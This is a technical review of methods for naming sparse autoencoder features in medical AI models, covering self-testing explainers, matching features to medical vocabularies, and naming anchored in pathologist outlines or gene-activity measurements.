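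Better examples won't help if the explainer misreads them. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of errors that AI models make when they describe chest radiographs, covers errors such as overstating severity, naming the wrong side of the body and reporting a pneumothorax on a normal image. An explainer that makes any of these errors could include it in a feature's name.

Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question the same but replaced the radiograph with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. MedGemma 1.5 4B changed only 53.5% of its previously correct answers. To test an explainer in a similar way, researchers could give it 15 random radiographs and ask what they have in common. If it confidently names a disease, it would probably do the same for a feature with no clear meaning.

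### Explainers that test their guesses

The explainers described so far write a name once and never find out whether it works. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the explainer run experiments on features of language models. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the feature.
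3. The researchers' program runs this text through the language model and measures the activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it or writes another test.
5. When the testing ends, it combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

Neuronpedia, a public website for features, described one feature as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". Someone reading only the strongest examples could easily miss this, because they would all fit the broader description.

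Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 12 layers from three language models. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from a feature's name that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its best example. Averaged over the layers, it was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 with SAGE. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a judge predicts from the name. It improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

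SAGE's larger gain is in writing texts that activate the feature, which is the task it practises. A name that is too narrow can score well on this measure, as on other generation tests, so the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is better evidence that the names improved. The study tested only ten features per layer. Each round of testing a feature used about 26,500 tokens, so one round for all 49,152 features in SAE-Rad would take about 1.3 billion.

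He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used feature activation to train the explainer itself. Their explainer receives a feature's direction as part of its internal activity, without reading any examples. They first trained it on existing Neuronpedia names, then had it propose several names for each new feature. Another model wrote texts based on each name, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. They trained the explainer to favor producing the name whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible name that scored lower, then repeated the process with the improved explainer.

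For a feature related to ships, the first version of the explainer model wrote the name "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts based on this name activated the feature strongly enough. After two rounds of training, the name included shipbuilding, the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and every text based on it did. Generative accuracy, the share of texts that activate the feature strongly enough, averaged 49% over six layers for the trained explainer's names, compared with 43% for names by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41% for names by GPT-5.

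This training may also encourage names that list several things. The score for a name is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces, so adding another possible trigger can raise the score and rarely lowers it. One name lists the programming language Dart, two of its code libraries and several programming terms. The text used to test it contained nearly all of these, so we can't tell from the high activation which of them are necessary to activate the feature. An explainer for radiographs trained in the same way might learn to write "edema with cardiomegaly and a central line" for a feature that responds only to the central line.

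*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) turns a feature's direction into a name without using examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps a record of each guess about a feature's meaning, the tests it led to and their results. A radiologist could use such a record to see which alternatives the explainer had ruled out.

### Why this is harder with medical images

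Some explainers already test their guesses on images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that looks for the visual details an image classifier relies on. It tests each conclusion on images with and without the detail, and starts again if the results don't match the conclusion.

Every step is harder with medical images. In the "can't" example, SAGE had to change only one word and could be sure that the new text contained it. To test "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", an explainer needs a radiograph with edema and a normal heart, but an image generator may enlarge the heart anyway, just as it might add a chest tube to an effusion. Someone must then check the image, and the vision-language models that could do this cheaply make the same kinds of mistakes as the explainer.

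The generator that Abdulaal and colleagues built can't produce a radiograph from a written description, because it takes a Rad-DINO vector as input.

He and colleagues train a version of a language model to name that model's own features, so that the vectors have the same size. This method would also be hard to apply to MedCLIP and Rad-DINO. Neither generates text, so no version of them could serve as the explainer. Researchers would have to connect a separate language model and teach it to interpret the vectors.

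Instead of using test images, Ferrando and colleagues give a vision-language model a blank white image, add a feature's direction to the activity of the model's image encoder and ask what the image shows. Without example images, the model gave none of the 300 background features the name of an animal, but its names were less accurate overall than those based on the strongest examples. To measure accuracy, the researchers generated images from each name and tested how well the feature's activation distinguished them from random photographs. For Gemma 3, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 with the blank image and 0.79 with the strongest examples and highlighted areas. Using the examples and the added direction together raised it to 0.84.

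The combined method could work for a medical model that has both an image encoder and a language model, such as MAIRA-2. Nobody knows whether such a model would describe a blank image sensibly, because its training images are real radiographs. It might also report findings that usually accompany a feature, as MAIRA-2 did when steering added a partial lung collapse along with an effusion to its report.

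Searching for real test cases may be the most practical option for now. After generating the name "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", an explainer could retrieve radiographs whose reports describe one finding and explicitly rule out the other, measure the feature's activation on them and revise the name. Requiring an explicit statement would avoid treating an unmentioned finding as absent, but it would leave fewer cases, and perhaps none for rare combinations.

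## Names taken from standard medical vocabularies

Two explainers may describe the same feature in different words. Researchers can avoid this by choosing every name from a fixed list of medical terms. If the medical model was trained on images paired with text, they can choose the names by comparing vectors, without using an explainer or looking at any images.

### Matching a feature to the closest term

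The method needs a vision-language model with one encoder for images and one for text, both producing vectors of the same length. Training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its caption or report. A term such as "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) therefore has a position in the same space as the images. Each feature of an SAE trained on the image vectors has a direction in that space too.

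Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used this to name SAE features of CLIP, a general-purpose vision-language model. If feature $j$ has the decoder direction $w_j$ and term $t_i$ has the text vector $e_i$, the name of the feature is

$$\hat{t}_j = \underset{t_i}{\arg\max}\ \frac{w_j \cdot e_i}{\lVert w_j \rVert\,\lVert e_i \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, and "arg max" means the term for which it is highest.

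This rule has a weakness. Suppose a feature of an abdominal CT model responds to fractured vertebrae and has the direction (1, 2, 2), and the vocabulary has three terms, none of them about bones.

| Term | Text vector | Dot product with the feature | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascites | (−3, 6, −2) | 5 | 0.24 |
| Gallstones | (6, 2, −3) | 4 | 0.19 |
| Fatty liver | (2, 3, −6) | −4 | −0.19 |

The feature gets the name "ascites", although its direction is 76 degrees from that term's, and unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart. The rule cannot return "none of these". If the vocabulary also contained "vertebral fracture", with the vector (2, 3, 6), that term would have a cosine of 0.95 with the feature, and the feature would get the right name.

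Rao and colleagues saw the same thing with real words. Their vocabulary was the 20,000 most frequent English words, and two of their features were named with the same word for bridges. When they removed that word, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" instead gave each feature its own accurate name. Similarly, a feature for chest tubes might be named "pneumothorax" if the vocabulary listed only diseases.

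A longer vocabulary has fewer gaps but produces more accidental matches. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. The best match for a random feature among three random terms would have a cosine of about 0.04, while the best among 10,000 would reach about 0.17. Real terms are related, so these figures are only a rough guide. Researchers could measure the effect for their own vocabulary by matching random directions to its terms and recording the cosine of each best match.

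### Leaving a feature without a name

The simplest remedy is to discard features whose best cosine falls below a threshold, as Rao and colleagues did in one test. In a separate test, they asked people to look at the images that most strongly activated features with high, intermediate and low cosines. When the cosine was lower, the images had less in common and the names tended to be less accurate.

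In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used empty text as the baseline. They represented each unit of an image classifier by the average vector of the images that activated it most strongly, and labeled the unit only if some term was closer to that vector than the empty text was. Some units that mattered for recognizing an ox stayed unlabeled. The researchers found that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. Labeling these units with the closest term anyway would have hidden this finding.

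Choosing the cut-off still takes judgement. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) counts a language model feature as meaningful only if the ten words it most promotes are similar enough in spelling and in the model's representation. The researchers tried various cut-offs by hand and settled on the median values from one layer. A median separates better features from worse ones, but we can't tell from it how many features have a correct name.

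### MedConcept's names for abdominal CT

*MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan et al., April 2026) applies cosine matching to abdominal CT. It uses Merlin, a vision-language model that turns a whole scan into one vector. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of two collections of scans.

The researchers built the vocabulary by searching UMLS for anatomical and disease terms and having ChatGPT add synonyms. They used Merlin's text encoder to turn each term into a vector, then named each feature after the term with the closest vector. They wanted one term per feature, so they describe a dictionary with as many features as terms. But this naming rule can give several features the same term and leave other terms unused. It also sets no minimum similarity, so every feature gets a name.

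They then compared the names with the patients' radiology reports. For each scan, they gave MedGemma the report and the names of the 25 most active features. MedGemma classified each name as aligned with the report, unaligned or uncertain.

| Collection | Scans | Median share aligned | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerlinPlus | 25,494 | About 0.30–0.35 | Mostly unaligned, with uncertain usually below 0.1 |
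| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | 9,262 | Below 0.1 | Over 0.8 unaligned |

The report for a typical MerlinPlus scan therefore supported about 8 of the 25 names, and the report for a typical AbdomenAtlas scan supported at most two.

On the best-scoring scans, the names formed sensible groups, such as terms for the liver and bile ducts, blood vessels and ascites. On scans with middling scores, many names described procedures or rare findings that the report didn't support. On the worst-scoring scans, the names were often vague words such as "patchy" and "hyperdense", which MedGemma usually marked as uncertain.

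When the researchers included the top 35 names, the aligned share on MerlinPlus fell moderately. They take this as a sign that more active features have better-supported names. When they varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, the scores hardly changed. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong.

A larger problem is that Haque and colleagues report no comparison with random names. "Liver" would be true of nearly every patient who has an abdominal scan, whatever the feature responds to. An aligned share of 0.30 would be good evidence for the method if terms drawn at random from the vocabulary scored 0.05, but it would mean very little if they scored 0.25. Renzulli and colleagues did include such a control for their chest radiograph names. They shuffled the names among the features, and fewer of the shuffled names reached high detection scores.

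### Do incomplete reports explain the low scores?

Haque and colleagues reply that radiology reports leave out much of what is visible, especially normal and secondary findings. A name that doesn't match the report may therefore be correct.

Studies of CT reports support this, but how often reports omit a finding depends on the finding. *Prevalence of Vertebral Fractures in CTPA's in Adults Aged 75 and Older* cites earlier research in which radiologists had initially reported only 9% to 16% of the vertebral fractures that later review confirmed on chest or abdominal CT. In the study's own scans, radiologists had reported 42.6%. *Incidental findings during lung low-dose computed tomography cancer screening*, a study from Australia and Canada, found that reports left out 43 of 155 vertebral fractures but only 32 of 705 cases of calcium in the heart's arteries. A correct name for a fracture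 feature could therefore look wrong for most patients with fractures, while a correct name for a calcium feature rarely would. Scores are more informative for findings that radiologists nearly always report.

Haque and colleagues attribute the low score on AbdomenAtlas to report density and documentation style, but the reply is even stronger than they make it because of how the reports were made. Bassi, Yavuz and colleagues (2025) explain in *RadGPT* that the scans came from 17 public datasets without radiology reports. Software outlined tumors in the liver, kidneys and pancreas, and radiologists corrected the outlines. A program then measured the tumors and filled in a template, which a language model turned into ordinary prose. These reports also cover a few other abnormalities, such as a fatty liver or an enlarged spleen. Only 3,955 of the 9,262 scans have tumors.

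Most of these reports therefore wouldn't mention gallstones or ascites even if they were obvious on the scan. A system with perfect names would also get a low score, so the result is poor evidence against MedConcept's names and no evidence for them. A better test would use the tumor outlines directly, for example by checking whether a feature named "kidney tumor" activates on the scans with an outlined kidney tumor.

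If a report doesn't mention gallstones, "uncertain" seems the right verdict on the name "gallstones", yet MedGemma judged over 80% of the names "unaligned". Haque and colleagues sometimes describe "unaligned" as contradiction and sometimes as a lack of support. Splitting the category in two would separate names that contradict the report from names that it doesn't mention.

For MerlinPlus, the reply could explain nearly all of the unaligned names or only some of them. Suppose a share $q$ of the names is true of the patient, and reports mention a share $m$ of the true ones. If the judge makes no mistakes, the aligned share is

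$$\text{aligned} = q \times m$$

An aligned share of 0.33 could mean that 94% of the names are true and reports mention 35% of those true names, or that 37% are true and reports mention 90% of those. Radiologists would have to check a sample of the names against the scans to find out which is closer.

### What a standard vocabulary adds

The strongest argument for a standard vocabulary is that other people already know what its terms mean. UMLS gives each concept an identifier and lists its synonyms, so "kidney stone" and "renal calculus" share one identifier. Free-text names make it hard to count distinct concepts. For example, Renzulli and colleagues list two features under the same two findings in reverse order. With identifiers, a program could detect the duplicate.

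Identifiers also make studies easier to compare. For example, two hospitals could check whether their models both have a feature for pleural effusion, even if their radiologists write in different languages. But the synonyms that ChatGPT adds to a vocabulary like MedConcept's help with such comparisons only if someone links them back to the UMLS entries.

A hierarchy of terms helps when the evidence doesn't support a precise name. If experts can't agree whether a feature responds to pleural effusion or pleural thickening, they can use the broader term "disease of the pleura". A hierarchy also allows partial credit, since calling an effusion a pleural disease is a smaller mistake than calling it a fracture.

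Matching also takes less computation than using an explainer, which would have to process a set of examples for every feature. Comparing 16,384 features with 10,000 terms takes about 164 million cosines, which a computer can calculate in seconds. Researchers can also build the vocabulary into the dictionary's training, as *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* does with UMLS terms taken from reports.

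### Why medical terms can fit images badly

Renzulli and colleagues considered cosine matching for MedCLIP and rejected it because of "the difficulty of constructing a robust medical vocabulary". UMLS has plenty of terms, but researchers have to pick out those for things visible on a radiograph, then add terms for things that matter for a model but not for a medical record, such as a skin fold or a badly positioned patient.

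Dreyer and colleagues used a vocabulary to name units in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The vocabulary included signs that dermatologists look for, such as a ragged border, but also hairs, rulers, band-aids and reddened skin. The network relied on rulers, band-aids and reddened skin, and a vocabulary limited to signs of disease would have had no correct name for the units involved.

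ICD-10 fits images less well than UMLS because its codes are grouped for statistics and billing. Pleural effusion (J90) is in the same small group as pneumothorax (J93) because both affect the pleura, but on a radiograph the fluid in an effusion looks white and the air in a pneumothorax looks dark. Pneumonia can look much more like an effusion, but its codes are in a different group. A feature that responds to any white area at the base of a lung would be active for conditions in both groups.

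Even with a perfect list of terms, the names would depend on how well the model's text half matches its image half. Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, provide a way to judge this match. They tested Pillar-0, a vision-language model for chest CT, on 18 findings in 1,564 scans, using two methods. One compared each scan's vector with the text vectors for "[finding] is present" and "[finding] is not present", much as cosine matching compares a feature with a term. The other used 600 labeled scans to choose, for each finding, the ten most informative numbers in the vector, and calculated a direction from the difference between scans with and without the finding.

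The text method had an average AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.798 for the method based on labeled scans. The image vectors therefore contain information about the findings that the text vectors only partly capture. For Merlin, the model behind MedConcept, the labeled-scan method had an F1 of 0.832. The text method's F1 was 0.741 in the original setting and 0.647 at an outside hospital. The AbdomenAtlas scans came from 138 institutions, so a similar drop may have contributed to MedConcept's low score on that dataset.

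These results suggest that researchers could name features without the text half, by comparing each feature's direction with directions calculated from labeled scans. But this would work only for the few dozen findings that have labels, while text can supply thousands of terms.

Some of what a model represents may have no close term in any vocabulary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) tried to rebuild each of CLIP's vectors from the vectors of a few terms out of 15,000. The rebuilt vectors worked well for classifying images, but by cosine similarity they were often no closer to the originals than vectors built from random directions. The paper attributes this poor match to information in the original vectors that is unrelated to meaning. An SAE trained to rebuild the original vectors has to represent this information too, and cosine matching would still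 give the resulting features medical names.

The terms closest to a feature can also name things associated with what it detects, rather than the thing itself. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) passes 98,619 words through a modified version of CLIP and names each feature after the words that activate it most. Its "British" feature activates on images of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. In a medical model, "heart failure" could similarly be closer to an effusion feature than "pleural effusion" is, because radiologists often mention heart failure and effusions together.

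### When a model's categories differ from ICD

Health-record models raise the opposite problem, because their input already consists largely of standard codes. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. A language model described the SAE's features, and the descriptions revealed clinical categories that differ from ICD's. Some individual features appeared to match known syndromes, groups of signs and conditions that tend to occur together.

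A feature can correspond to a real condition without matching any single code. Suppose a feature activates on patients who have cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), ascites and low sodium in the blood. ICD-10 puts these in three different chapters. A liver specialist would recognise them as decompensated cirrhosis, the stage at which the liver can no longer function adequately, but ICD-10 has no single code for it. The nearest code, for cirrhosis, would be too broad a name, because many people with cirrhosis have neither ascites nor low sodium.

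In other cases the mismatch could be a mistake, and there is more than one place to look for it.

| Source of the mismatch | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| The name | New patients who fit the description don't activate the feature |
| The model | The feature groups patients by how staff record their care, not by their condition |
| The SAE | An SAE with different settings finds categories closer to ICD's in the same activity |
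| ICD | The patients share test results or outcomes that no single code captures |

The study also found that the SAE's features are organised by how common things are. Using artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs mostly recover frequent directions. An SAE might therefore give a common condition several features and a rare one none, even if the model represents both well.

The study compared its features' activations with patient groups defined by ICD codes, which the researchers had held out for this purpose, and found that the two agreed. This is good evidence that the features carry information about real diagnoses, but it can't validate categories that differ from ICD, because partial agreement with a code could also mean that a feature is badly named. For example, a feature for decompensated cirrhosis would agree only partly with the code for cirrhosis.

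In the other test, the researchers changed the activity of some features and measured the effect on features in later layers. The results support the claim that the model builds syndromes from simpler features, but they don't show that the syndromes' names are right. A more direct test of the cirrhosis feature would take patients who have the cirrhosis code and compare those who activate the feature with those who don't. If the first group has worse liver test results and dies sooner, the feature captures a difference that the code leaves out.

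## Names anchored in expert annotation or laboratory measurement

The methods described so far start from a feature and look for words that fit it. Researchers can also start from a finding that experts have already marked in images. They measure how well each feature's activation separates the marked places from the rest, then give the finding's name to the features that separate them best. Both the name and the labels needed to test it exist before the search begins.

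### Naming features after the forms of prostate glands

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, applied this approach to prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal structure. In Gleason pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they are poorly formed, fused or cribriform (full of holes, like a sieve). In pattern 5, the tumor cells form cords or solid groups instead of glands, sometimes with dead tissue in the middle (comedonecrosis). Patients with cribriform glands or comedonecrosis tend to do worse, so these structures matter as well as the grade.

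The researchers used UNI2-h, a pathology foundation model, to turn each 32-micrometre square of tissue into a vector of 1,536 numbers. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on squares from 4,048 biopsy slides, without labels. About 48 features are active on an average square.

The labels came from a public collection that Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. The collection contains 1,015 small discs of tissue, called cores. Three pathologists outlined nine kinds of structure on each core.

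Zafeiriou and colleagues then used 812 cores to align the SAE with these outlines. For each morphology, an added layer predicts what share of the three readers marked a given square. A feature can contribute to this prediction only through a gate, and the training loss rises with the number of open gates, so training leaves gates open only for the features that most help the prediction. A feature gets the morphology's name if its gate is above 0.5 after training.

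Three morphologies were too rare to model reliably. The other six gave names to 69 features and left 1,979 unnamed.

| Morphology | Gleason pattern | Named features | Features linked most strongly to this morphology | AUC | AUC range over seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 20 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 10 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 |
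| Cords | 5 | 15 | 14 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups | 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 |

To calculate the AUC, the researchers added up the scaled activations of a morphology's features on each square and measured how well this sum picked out the squares that at least two readers had marked. For each core, they used an alignment trained without any cores from the same three readers, so a feature couldn't score well just by matching one group's marking habits.

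### What it means for features to share names

The six sets have 89 members but only 69 different features, so some features have more than one name. The two Gleason pattern 4 sets have 41 members and 34 different features, so seven features are named for both cribriform glands and poorly formed or fused ones. The three pattern 5 sets have 32 members but only 20 different features. One other feature has names from two Gleason patterns.

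A shared feature may respond to something that two morphologies have in common. For example, cords and solid groups both lack the open space in the middle of a gland, so "tumor cells without gland openings" might be a better name than either. Or the feature may respond to only one of them and get the other name from tissue where both occur. Zafeiriou and colleagues favor this second explanation for pattern 5 because the readers often drew these morphologies together. Squares with solid groups and no cords nearby would help decide between the two explanations.

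The fourth column of the table shows how many features would keep each name if a feature could be named only for the morphology with its highest lift. Lift compares the readers' votes for a morphology where the feature is active with their votes for it on all squares. Each feature has its highest lift for just one morphology, so the column counts no feature twice. The column total is 64, so 64 of the 69 features would keep one of their names. The other five have their highest lift for a morphology they are not named for. Solid groups would keep only three features, and comedonecrosis only one.

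### Testing the names on new tissue

The cribriform name also fit biopsy images from another hospital. The researchers applied the cribriform features to these images without retraining, using cribriform labels they had not used before, and the AUC was 0.849. It fell to 0.789 on images of pattern 4 alone, where the features had to distinguish cribriform glands from the structures most like them. This second comparison is a better test of the name because it uses hard negatives. Both figures are uncertain because the test covered only 21 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one is 0.629 to 0.963.

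A network trained directly on UNI2-h's vectors using the same outlines scored 0.822 and 0.746 on these two tests, so adding up named features worked about as well as training a separate detector.

The results were also stable for five of the six morphologies, whose AUC changed by less than 0.01 over seven alignment runs. Three of these runs started from separately trained SAEs, which usually learn different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that the named morphologies don't depend on one particular dictionary. That is reasonable for the features as a group, but the result doesn't show that the same individual features reappear, because the alignment pushes every dictionary towards the same outlines.

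The type of scanner made more difference. On tumor tissue, the 69 named features supplied 38% of the total activation in scans from two machines and 31% in a third machine's scans of the same biopsies. Agreement with two of the three pathologists on the final grade was also clearly lower for the third machine's scans. A comparison system that used UNI2-h's vectors directly had a similar problem, so the researchers think the problem arises before the SAE.

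### Does the grade depend on the named features?

A grading network takes all 2,048 features, named and unnamed, as input and predicts the Gleason pattern of each square. The researchers set the named features to zero to find out how much the network relies on them. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched to the named set in size and in how often the features are active. The table gives the results for 100 test slides.

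| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in predictions of this pattern | Range for 20 random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

On all 506 test slides, removing the named features cut predictions by 98%, 49% and 90%, which shows that the network relies on them. About half of the pattern 4 predictions remained, so some of the evidence for pattern 4 must lie in unnamed features.

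The random sets are a useful control but not a strict one. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for a median of 42% of the activation on tumor tissue and 12% elsewhere. An unnamed feature that is active just as often may be active mostly in healthy tissue, where removing it would hardly affect a tumor's grade. A stricter control would remove unnamed features that are just as active in the same tumors.

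The removals also support the names of whole Gleason patterns better than those of single morphologies. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 predictions, probably because most of the five also belong to the cord set, whose removal eliminated 69%. Such a large drop would be surprising if the five features responded only to comedonecrosis, since pattern 5 often occurs without it.

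### What the labels provide and what they cost

These names are easy to check because pathologists drew the outlines without knowing about the features. No explainer can add a detail that the images don't support, and anyone with new outlines can measure whether a name still fits. The approach also loses little accuracy. In a matched comparison on slides from the original hospital, a grading network using the SAE's features did slightly worse than one using UNI2-h's vectors. On slides from another hospital, the SAE-based network did better for patterns 4 and 5.

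The main limitation is that researchers can name only the features that match something they chose to label. The collection has no labels for ink, tissue folds or scanner type, so a feature that responds to one of these would stay among the 1,979 without a name. Some structures that readers did outline, such as glomeruloid glands, were too rare to get features of their own, a problem the researchers expect larger collections of outlines to solve.

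Another drawback is that the alignment changes the features, because it continues to train the SAE's encoder and decoder while the added layer learns to predict the outlines. The loss still rewards accurate reconstruction, which limits the change, but before the alignment a named feature may have responded to something less specific or something different. The count of 69 therefore doesn't measure how many features of an ordinary SAE have a medical meaning, and comparing it with the 1.8% of MAIRA-2's features that had good names would be misleading. Repeating the search with the original SAE held fixed would show how many of the 69 were already there and how many the alignment helped to create, but none of the study's five comparison systems does this.

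### When the experts disagree

Expert labels are less reliable when the experts disagree. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, 23 members of an expert panel graded the same 87 cases, and at least two-thirds of them chose the same grade in only 51.

Mittmann and colleagues measured how well each group of three readers agreed on whether a core contained a given Gleason pattern. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.23 to 1.00. The readers could see a Gleason score that other pathologists had already given the core. They were free to disagree with it, but seeing it may still have made their answers more similar. Drawing the same outline around the same structure also requires much more agreement than judging whether a pattern is present.

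Disagreement between experts limits a feature's score. For example, if two pathologists each mark 30 of 100 squares as cribriform but have only 20 of those squares in common, their agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.52.

| Squares that activate the feature | F1 by the first pathologist's labels | F1 by the second's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that both marked | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The 30 that the first marked | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
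| The 40 that at least one marked | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

No feature can average more than 0.86 in this example, but on labels that everyone accepts, that score would mean that the feature or its name was partly wrong. The example also shows that three different features could all reasonably be named "cribriform glands".

This makes the low AUC of 0.759 for poorly formed and fused glands hard to interpret. The features may be poor, or the readers may disagree about what counts as poorly formed. Scoring each reader's outlines against the other two readers' outlines would show how well an expert does on the same task, and so how much of the shortfall is due to the features.

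Zafeiriou and colleagues handle disagreement sensibly by training on the share of readers who marked a square instead of a single verdict. A feature named "cribriform" therefore tracks how likely pathologists are to use that label, which is not quite the same as whether the tissue is cribriform. On cores the system had never used, the AUC of the combined features for pattern 5 also varied from 0.846 to 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists supplied the labels.

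### Experts who name features after training

Experts can also name features that an SAE has already learned, which leaves the features unchanged and doesn't limit the names to a list. In 2024, Le and colleagues inspected features by hand and compared their activations with cell counts from another model. This worked well for the plasma-cell feature described earlier, but the best correlation for fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue, was only 0.21. Such a low value could mean that the SAE had no good feature for fibroblasts or that the other model counted them badly. In 2025, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reported strong correlations for plasma cells and for lymphocytes, another type of immune cell. It found no such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs.

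In a much larger project from June 2026, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained an SAE on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 types of cancer and obtained about 10,000 features that are active often enough to study. They found that the patches that activate a feature most strongly are often not enough to interpret it, because the important differences between tissues can be subtle. They therefore also showed pathologists a series of generated images in which one feature's activation gradually increases.

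In real images, two features that helped a model predict a mutation in lung cancer both seemed to respond to hobnailing, where tumor cells bulge into the opening of a gland. In generated images, raising the activation of one feature added hobnailed glands and the connective tissue around them. Raising the other mainly made the cells lining the glands longer and darker. The two features therefore need different names, if the image generator shows their effects accurately.

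A simpler expert test requires no names. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that assigns billing codes to clinical notes. For each feature they tested, they took the four words or word pieces that activated it most strongly, added a random one, and asked a physician and a medical trainee to find the one that didn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

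| Source of the features | Odd word found |
|---|---|
| SAE, first design | 49% |
| SAE, second design | 56% |
| The model's original dimensions | 45% |
| Random encoder | 44% |

If the experts always found the odd word when the other four had something in common, and guessed when they didn't, about 36% and 45% of the SAE features would be coherent, compared with 30% of the random encoder's features. With only 100 features tested for most methods, these differences could be due to chance. The random encoder probably did well because the language model already gives related words similar vectors, so even an arbitrary direction picks out related words.

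The test measures whether a feature's strongest examples belong together, which is useful to know before naming it. Passing doesn't guarantee that a name exists, because the experts never had to say what the four words shared. The study also used a medical language model as a judge. It found the odd word for 46% and 44% of the SAE features, and for 58% of the word lists that the coding model had learned to associate with each billing code. As with the prostate features, labels produced groups that were easier to recognise, but only for concepts already on the list.

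### Finding the labels without an SAE

If researchers have labels, they may not need an SAE to locate a finding. In the chest CT study described earlier, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues detected each finding from ten of the vector's 1,152 numbers, or channels. The average AUC was 0.798 with ten channels and 0.793 with all 1,152, so the ten contain about as much usable information as the whole vector.

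An individual channel doesn't necessarily have a meaning of its own, because the published lists overlap. Calcium in the artery walls and calcium in the heart's arteries share nine of their ten channels, and fluid around the lungs and fluid around the heart share six. Channel 792 is on the lists for five findings, including emphysema and an enlarged heart. It would therefore be wrong to name it the "emphysema channel", although the ten channels on the emphysema list can together detect emphysema.

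The channels are also less essential than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, a finding's score "collapses" when the researchers switch off its channels, but in the results this lowers the AUC for that finding by an average of only 0.006. The effect is tiny but specific, since the AUC for other findings hardly changes. Although ten channels can be enough to detect a finding, the rest of the vector must contain nearly the same information.

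This method is simpler than training and aligning an SAE if the goal is only to detect a known finding. An SAE is more useful for exploring what else the model represents, because it also produces features that no one has labeled. Nobody has compared the two on the same medical model with the same labels, so it isn't clear whether an SAE's features would share fewer findings than the original channels.

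### Gene activity in place of words

Laboratory measurements can replace expert labels for some concepts. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models*, published in November 2026, compares features with gene activity measured in the same slice of tissue. The laboratory method records where each gene's transcripts, the molecules copied from it, are in the slice. Plasma cells, for example, have high activity in the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1, so a map of these genes' activity shows where plasma cells are without anyone having to recognise them.

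The benchmark uses published lists of marker genes to define 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells or ovarian cancer cells. For each of 11 image models, the researchers trained an SAE without any gene data and sorted its features by direction into 3,000 groups. They then looked for the group whose activation best followed each identity across 112,056 tissue patches.

The score penalises groups that follow several identities. Different immune cells often gather in the same place, so some overlap is unavoidable. The researchers work out, for example, how strongly a group that followed only T cells would correlate with B cells, and penalise only the correlation above that level. The penalty raised the number of different groups matched to the 52 identities from between 34 and 43 to between 46 and 51. It favours groups that can have a single name, whereas the prostate study allowed several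 names for one feature.

The matches are real but weak, with an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.37 between an identity and its best group, depending on the image model. In a comparison on 27 identities, a model trained directly to predict the gene maps reached 0.33 to 0.54. The true gap is probably wider, because that model was tested on tissue it had not been trained on, while the benchmark chose each best group and scored it on the same tissue.

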